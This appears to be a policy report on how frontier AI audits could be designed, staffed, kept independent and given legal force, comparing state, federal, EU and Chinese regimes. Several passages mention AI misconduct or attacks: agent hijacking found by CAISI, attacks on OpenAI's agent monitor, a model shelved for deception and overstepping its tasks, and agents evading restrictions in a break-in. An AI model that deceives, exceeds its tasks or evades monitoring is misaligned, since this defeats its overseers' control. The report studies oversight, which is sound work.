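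### A sample audit plan

The plan below is for a hypothetical closed model that its developer wants to use internally and then release. It is designed to reach AAL-2 and tests whether the model can break into a company's network and whether its agents stay within their instructions. Testing for a red line on biological weapons would need different specialists and probably more time. The working days, staff-days and sample sizes are assumptions.

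| Working days (assumed) | Task | Documents and access | Tests and checks | Staff-days (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Secure the test environment | Network plans; incident log for the past year; list of models in internal use | Specialists try to break out; staff rehearse an emergency stop | 40 |
| 11–30 | Measure hacking ability | Version without safeguards; written reasoning; permission to fine-tune | 29 attacks on a simulated network, then more with better tools | 100 |
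| 21–30 | Repeat the developer's tests | Test code and complete results, including discarded runs | Five tests that the auditor selects | 20 |
| 11–40 | Examine the company's practice | Safety plan; approval records; computing records; past alerts | 15 interviews; three past alerts traced from warning to decision | 60 |
| 31–40 | Test the release version | Final safeguards and settings | Attempts to get round the safeguards; long tasks, some of them impossible | 40 |
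| 41–50 | Write the report | Developer's corrections of factual errors | An auditor from outside the team repeats one key result | 40 |
| 51–55 | Check the product before launch | The version that customers will get, with its settings | Comparison with the version that the team tested | 10 |

The total is 310 staff-days over 11 weeks. At an assumed $3,000 per staff-day, staff would cost $930,000, close to the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for AAL-2. Computing would add little at first. Help Net Security reported a median cost of $168 per run for one model on AISI's hardest simulation. At that price, 29 runs would cost less than $5,000, though better elicitation would cost more.

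Nobody runs the model without safeguards until the environment has passed its check on day 10. The developer does not give the model wide access to its own systems before the hacking results arrive on day 30. If the model succeeds in any of the 29 runs, the developer has not shown that it meets a 10% limit. The auditors should then warn the makers of the affected software at once, because waiting for the finished report would delay the warning by four weeks.

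The auditor's report states the audit's scope, anything left out and why, the assurance level, and the conclusions with the reasoning behind them. It also recommends fixes for any problems. The company's board and the regulator receive the full report, and the public receives a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. After the AI system's release, any change on an agreed list triggers a new test. The plan allows ten working days for this test, which is also an assumption.

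A law that gives the regulator a fixed review period has to allow for this timetable or start the period when the report arrives. If the developer gives the auditors only three weeks, they can secure the environment and do a shorter hacking test, but they will have to drop most of the work on the company's practice and label the result AAL-1.

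## Choosing auditors and keeping them independent

The sample audit plan requires auditors who can attack a simulated network, interview managers and write an unwelcome conclusion about a company that may be paying them. Few organisations can do all of this, and nearly all of them need the developers' cooperation to do the work. A law on audits must therefore specify who selects the auditor, who pays, who decides whether the auditor is competent and who can end the audit.

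### The candidates

| Candidate | Skill | Security clearance | Capacity | Conflict of interest | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Strong on hacking and weapons | Staff can obtain it | Depends on public budgets | The government may favour its own companies, or want the ability for itself | By voluntary agreement, unless a law requires more |
| Private audit firm | Strong on company procedures, less tested on frontier models | Varies by firm | Can probably grow fastest | The developer is a customer, sometimes for other services too | By contract |
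| Non-profit evaluator | Strong on how models behave | Often lacking | Small teams | Needs the developer's goodwill to get access | By contract |
| Team embedded in the company | That of the organisation that sends it | The same | A few people per developer | Daily contact with the staff it examines | Potentially the deepest |

Government institutes have already found serious faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI first thought attackers could not use them, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. But CAISI had access under a voluntary agreement.

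Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants mandatory government reviews. He argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them, MeriTalk reports. He has a good case on weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret, but an auditor needs no clearance to learn whether managers ignored an alert. Government reviews can also be hard for the public to check. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to a confidential process and asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal agencies review frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

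Non-profit evaluators can achieve a lot with few people. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for about 70 moderate-assurance audits at $1 million each, but METR also has to fund its research.

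Trade groups argued that Illinois's audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that the requirement starts only in 2028 and that the law will create demand for auditors. By then there could plausibly be enough auditors to check companies' paperwork, but specialists in frontier models are harder to train, and developers compete to hire them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations pool their experts or subcontract parts of an audit.

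### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to report their pollution to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator on 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, entered a reformed system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. In the reformed system, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technical staff repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

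Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

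Common funding of audits would be easy to copy for AI. If eight developers each needed two audits a year at $1 million per audit, together they could pay $16 million a year into a fund that the regulator controls. An auditor would then have no reason to please a developer in the hope of being hired again.

Random assignment would be weaker if few organisations were qualified. If only five can do the work and two are excluded because they recently worked for the developer, the draw is among three, and the developer can build relationships with all of them in advance. A draw might also assign a biology audit to a team that is good at testing for hacking ability, so the regulator would need a separate list for each subject.

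Repeat checks work well for recorded tests if the developer keeps the exact model version the auditor tested. They work less well for judgements about management, because two honest auditors can disagree. Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants against a legal limit, whereas a frontier auditor often has to work out what to measure. The Gujarat reform gave auditors a reason to report what they found, but it could not have helped them find a danger that nobody knew how to test for.

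### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required an annual bias audit of software that employers use to screen job candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the results.

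For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers owe to job candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use the software it covers, and each employer decides for itself whether it has to comply. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) adds that an employer has no legal duty to act when an audit finds a disparity.

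Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. The agency had received only two complaints in two years.

The law also leaves much of the audit's content open. City rules define the audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes a minimum set of calculations, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). The rules don't specify whether the auditor examines the software alone or the whole hiring process. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they also let the auditor decide what form of access to use and how to interpret the evidence. An employer can therefore shop around for an undemanding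 auditor.

A frontier audit law would have less trouble finding the companies it covers, because there are few of them and their products are famous. A training-compute threshold would also leave them less room to exempt themselves. The loose definition of an audit is a more worrying precedent, because a frontier developer has far more to hide than an employer and more money to spend on finding a lenient auditor. The comptroller's findings also suggest that governments should have someone check the agency that supervises the audits.

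### California's two laws

California's governor approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the requirements. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

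An auditor with this designation may take a market-rate fee from the company it audits, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor still has an incentive to please the company so that it is hired again next year, as Gujarat's auditors did under the old system. Designated auditors must report changes in their funding to the agency and the legislature each year, but SB 813 doesn't make them publish what they found at particular companies, and it explicitly doesn't require developers to hire them. California Assembly's *SB 813* analyses an earlier version, which would have set up a state commission and counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits. The final law has no commission and defines an audit more narrowly, as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

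The second law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may work as an auditor. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without joining a public registry. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not retaliate against their own whistleblowers. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

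Earlier drafts of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the 12 months before it. The final version forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company only during the audit, so they can pursue one as soon as it ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor. Because the profession is so small, a long cooling-off period would keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing, so a year may be a reasonable compromise.

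### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord. Each company promises internal controls on its models and an internal team to check them. It will also work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). An independent board committee receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

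The committee is the accord's main protection for auditors, because they can take findings to it without going through the managers they are examining. But the company selects the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it is still undecided who funds the auditors, what access they get and how they report.

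The phrase "as intended" makes the outside assessment a kind of compliance check, which a company with weak controls can still pass. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. Legislators who do so would need to add a standard for the controls themselves.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

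In October six METR employees began working inside Anthropic, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague.

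Some other outside evaluators have weaker rights at Anthropic than METR does. The company plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier even though it is checking one of the gravest risks, as a reviewer of the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

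Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but their partnership gives it a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

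OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and can set its own priorities within that run. It had proposed a broader survey.
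- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, but can't publish results about models that stay inside the company.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. It may still withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that, which warns readers but doesn't tell them what the employee said.

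Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that OpenAI's assessors have narrow scopes and cannot see the company's internal Slack chats. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

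The restrictions on conversation matter more because, a month earlier, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Some of the most useful evidence in the Hugging Face case was what staff had noticed in May, and an auditor can miss such evidence if employees are afraid to mention it.

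OpenAI says its programme is a way to meet its commitments under the accord. Thezvi finds that plausible, but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what the two chief executives promised. But both companies chose their evaluators, and no law requires either company to invite them back.

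### Who controls the auditor

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who judges competence | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, as with CAISI | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Government, and the developer if access is voluntary |
| Auditor hired freely, as the accord allows | Developer | Usually the developer | Developer | Developer |
| Auditor from a state list, as under SB 813 | Developer | Developer | State agency | Developer; the agency can also withdraw the designation |
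| Embedded evaluator under a voluntary agreement | Developer, with the evaluator's consent | Developer or the evaluator's own funders | Developer | Either side, within the contract |
| Assigned auditor, adapted from Gujarat | Regulator | Developers, through a common fund | Regulator | Regulator |

A regulator can combine these arrangements. It could have a government institute test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and assign private or non-profit auditors to examine the company as an embedded team. If the regulator also controlled the contract, the team would keep its close access without depending on the developer's goodwill. The risk to independence would then shift to the regulator, which may be under pressure to clear a national champion's model. Publishing the assignments and having a separate body repeat some of the checks would make such pressure easier to detect.

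### Leaks, cost and liability

Developers worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would discourage staff from speaking freely. METR proposes private staff interviews instead. If the bar on working at two companies applied to whole organisations, a few developers could occupy most of the qualified auditors.

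To prevent leaks, METR restricts access to information inside its own organisation. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information within an internal silo. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's material. These restrictions protect against gossip and careless sharing better than against a determined thief. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so a law can reasonably require auditors to meet the same security standards as developers.

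Secrecy can also hide evidence of danger, because details of a model's training may be both valuable to a competitor and essential for judging the model's risks. Reuters reports that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions, and OpenAI says it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. A law could avoid most of this bargaining by giving the regulator the full report and letting it rule on disputed redactions in the public version.

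An audit costs little for a company that can train a frontier model, but supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered all of this and only 20 auditors registered, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which would drive out small non-profits. With 1,000 auditors, the fee would be $5,000 to $10,000. Many auditors may register in California because its registry covers more than frontier AI, but a registry for frontier auditors alone would need public money or a levy on developers.

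Liability can discourage both developers and auditors from taking part in audits. A developer may fear that a frank report will help someone sue it, and an auditor who earned $1 million may fear a claim for billions after a disaster. Complete immunity would remove much of the pressure to be careful. SB 813 takes a middle course for developers. It lets a court treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, and it creates no liability solely for failing to follow a standard identified under the law. For auditors, a legislature could cap damages for honest mistakes and leave them fully liable for reports they knew to be false.

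### Signs of capture

An audit system is captured when it serves the companies it examines instead of the public. Outsiders can't see most of an auditor's work, but they can spot several warning signs if the law requires the relevant records to be published.

| Sign | What an outsider can compare | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Results bunch just on the safe side of a limit | Published scores and the legal pass mark | Developers stop improving a safeguard once it passes |
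| Repeat checks find many more problems | The original report and the second one | The second team had better tools or a later version |
| Critical auditors lose their contracts | Lists of auditors by year, next to their conclusions | Planned rotation |
| Reports never lead to a delay or a repair | Conclusions and the company's later actions | The company fixed problems before the report |
| The scope shrinks or redactions grow | Successive reports on the same company | A real security risk |
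| Auditors and developers exchange staff or sell each other services | Registers of interests and job announcements | Few people have the necessary skills |
| Employees stop talking to auditors | The number of interviews, and how many took place without a manager | Staff have little to report |

With only a handful of audits a year, results may cluster by chance. Repeat checks give stronger evidence because they don't rely on the first auditor's honesty. In New York, a single repeat review of 32 companies found 17 cases, while the first review had found one. The regulator should choose which audits to repeat and not tell the auditor or the developer until the first report is final.

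## Giving audit findings legal force

An auditor can report a danger but cannot stop a release. The laws and bills of late 2026 attach very different consequences to a bad finding. The mildest laws and bills only require the developer to publish it. Others allow a fine, a delayed or blocked release, or an order to shut the model down.

### State laws: publication and fines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Neither law requires an audit, as the law firm Cooley points out.

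Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these developers must each hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require this.

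SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not require an audit before each release. A developer only has to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. The report summarises the developer's own risk assessments and the part, if any, that outside evaluators played in them. A developer that releases four models in a year can satisfy the law with one audit after the fourth release.

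The law includes a requirement that resembles a licence. From 2027, no large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement lists addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The attorney general can sue a developer that broke its own safety framework, and Cooley warns that the audit's findings may serve as evidence, though a bad audit report is not in itself an offence. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. A developer can reduce the risk of a fine by promising less in its framework.

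The state may not see everything the auditor found. The developer redacts the report before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles officials to the full version. Officials would have to rely on the developer's explanation of what it removed and why.

### Stronger powers in the EU and China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer with $10 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to $300 million, compared with $1 million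 for a first violation in Illinois.

But the Commission does not approve models in advance. Developers must evaluate models with "systemic risk", a category that EU law presumes to start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, signatories also promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate these models. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, the developer has to treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could apply quite often as long as evaluators are scarce.

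China's regulators can block the launch of a generative AI service. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the company waits for them to accept the filing before it launches. Under the accompanying technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample drawn from a bank of questions it should not answer. Most of these questions concern forbidden content, including political speech, so a model could pass and still be good at hacking. The rules also do not apply to models that a company uses only internally. China's system therefore shows that a government can make companies wait for a test before launch, but it offers little evidence on testing for catastrophic risks.

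Vietnam's AI law also requires audits and independent testing before deployment, according to Cooley, but it applies them to systems in high-risk uses.

### US federal proposals: delay, refusal and shutdown

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, a developer can voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a bad result has no legal consequence.

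The American AI Security Act would make such reviews mandatory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, access to a model and information about its training before releasing it or a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The review would cover serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was deceptive and tended to go beyond its tasks. The review would not cover those faults unless they enabled one of the listed harms.

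Senate negotiators' draft AI bill would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also owe a duty of care, which would require them to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not settled who would test the models or how far the government's power would extend.

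The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would combine regular audits with emergency powers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit, and the very largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier with access to their records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

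Two definitions in the bill would probably end up in court. Under the first, verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest verifiers could disagree widely about that, and a company that forecasts enormous benefits could justify almost any risk. Under the second, a risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending". A regulator could argue that a risk is present as soon as novices can use a model to make a weapon, while the developer could reply that nothing is impending until somebody tries. The secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, so the ambiguity favours the developer.

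Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would act on reported incidents rather than audit findings. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop their systems and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exempt a new model during its first months on the market, when the least is known about it.

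The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt development before the safety rules were written. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune systems above 10^25 FLOP until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules. Developers also could not deploy unreleased systems. Reckless violations of some provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison. Slow hiring by the administration would prolong the pause, and a ban on fine-tuning, read literally, would stop developers from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw. The definition of superintelligence in the permanent ban is also a problem. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to access secured systems without authorisation among the bill's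 criteria. Some existing models might qualify if meeting one criterion were enough.

The wording of these laws affects whether they would cover the Hugging Face break-in. Illinois counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in would probably qualify only if the agents' evasion of their restrictions counted as dangerous deception of the developer. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists loss of control without requiring an injury. Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but their bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the developer doesn't offer to others. The break-in began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

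### The laws and bills compared

The table runs roughly from the mildest consequence to the most severe.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Examination | Strongest consequence of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | In force, voluntary | Government access for up to 30 days | None in law |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer's own assessment | Publication; fine of up to $1 million |
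| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Developer's own assessment | Publication; fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual compliance audit | Publication; fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| American AI Security Act | In House committees since 10 November | NSA review before release | Delay until the developer follows the recommendations |
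| China's 2023 rules | In force | Security assessment before public launch | Refusal |
| Senate draft | No published text | Undecided | Refusal, which a court can review |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Developer's evaluation; outside evaluation under the code; Commission's own tests | Fine of up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal or recall |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees; sponsor is rewriting it | Annual audit; continuous verification of the very largest developers | Suspension, including of internal use |
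| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | Incident reports | Shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee in both chambers | New department's safety rules | Ban on development; prison |

The federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Trump stays in office until 2029, and his June order ruled out mandatory licensing. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

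The Senate talks had stopped before the election. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote the Republican negotiator, Ted Cruz, as saying there was no bipartisan agreement yet. He has since said he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. Her framework calls for federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits but leaves the enforcement mechanism open, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

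In the House, Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. A law requiring audits or incident reports looks more likely to win enough Republican votes than a ban on development, though the shutdown bills have active sponsors.

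### One model under three regimes

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a closed model ready for release on 1 May 2028. The model can carry out a dangerous cyberattack, but the developer's own tests did not detect this capability. A reviewer who starts on 1 May needs six weeks to find it, as in the sample audit plan. The table rests on three assumptions: each law applies alone, Congress has passed the two federal bills as introduced, and the Illinois auditor reports every January.

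| Date | Illinois SB 315 | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Developer publishes its report and releases the model | NSA gets access and the release waits | Developer publishes its report and releases the model; verifier starts testing |
| 31 May | Model on sale | First 30 days end and the NSA extends the review | Model on sale |
| 12 June | Model on sale | NSA finds the danger and recommends safeguards | Verifier finds the danger |
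| 15 June | Model on sale | Developer adds the safeguards | Secretary receives the referral and suspends the model |
| 30 June | Model on sale | Review period ends; release can follow if the safeguards are in place | Model suspended |
| 30 July | Model on sale | Model on sale with safeguards | Provisional order expires; a final order can last until 28 October |
| 31 January 2029 | Auditor delivers the annual report | | |
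| 2 March 2029 | Last day to publish the redacted report | | |

In Illinois, the public may have to wait up to ten months after a model's release to read the auditor's report. The report might not mention a danger that a hacking test would reveal, because a compliance audit does not have to include one.

Under the FRONTIER Act, attackers have the model for 45 days before the suspension, which would come too late for an open-weight model. The verifier has access at any time and could start testing earlier, but the summary mentions no requirement that the developer wait for the result. Only the NSA review keeps the model from the public until someone outside the company has tested it.

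The review puts the developer at a competitive disadvantage. Epoch AI found in 2026 that a typical leading model stayed in front for roughly 49 days, which is 11 days shorter than a 60-day review. If a rival that doesn't have to wait overtakes the model after 49 days, on 19 June, the reviewed model never leads the market.

The developer can shorten the wait by giving the NSA an almost finished version while the developer's own staff are still testing. The NSA would then have to check that the final version is not materially different, which took ten working days in the sample plan. The same review would also delay a rival by about 60 days, so the order of releases might hardly change.

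### When the reviewer misses the deadline

Suppose the NSA is busy with other models and starts testing on 22 May. The results of its hacking tests now arrive on 3 July, but the review period still ends on 30 June. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer could release the model on 1 July, two days before the NSA learns that it is dangerous.

OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law had a similar rule, and its reviewer, the government institute CAISI, could not block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) objects that such a review binds developers least when the agency is overloaded. Publishing the findings does not prevent the release, and liability after a catastrophe does not undo the harm. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

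OpenAI's rule does protect developers from an agency that never decides. If the agency's silence counted as refusal, a government could keep a product off the market by leaving the agency short of staff, or by setting aside the file of a company it disliked. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. In this example, another 30 days would run to 30 July, leaving nearly four weeks after the hacking results to agree on safeguards.

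As with the burden of proof in testing, what happens when the agency misses its deadline should depend on whether victims can recover from the harm. If a model could help with biological weapons, it should stay off the market until the agency or a court decides. If the harm is repairable, the law can allow release after one extension. In both cases the agency should have to explain the delay in writing, and the clock should stop while the developer is withholding documents, so that the developer can't run out the time by answering slowly.

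### Lost competitiveness

Critics of strict rules warn that delay weakens American companies against foreign ones. The size of this effect depends on which activity the law delays. Epoch AI estimated that closed models, mostly American, were four months ahead of open-weight models, mostly Chinese. A 60-day review before release would therefore cut the lead that customers see by about half if Chinese developers did not have to wait. American developers could still use their models internally and train the next ones during the review, so their technical lead would shrink much less.

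A pause on training would reduce the technical lead itself, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets no end date for its pause. The objection is strong against that bill unless other countries pause too. It is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because most models would be released on schedule and only an emergency order would hold one back.

### The advantage to large firms

A fixed cost burdens a small company more than a large one. Khan compares audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it tries to join the frontier. The bills include financial thresholds meant to avoid this. The FRONTIER Act's audit duty applies only to companies with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months. A $1 million audit would be 0.1% of that $1 billion, but a 60-day wait could hurt a start-up with one product much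 more.

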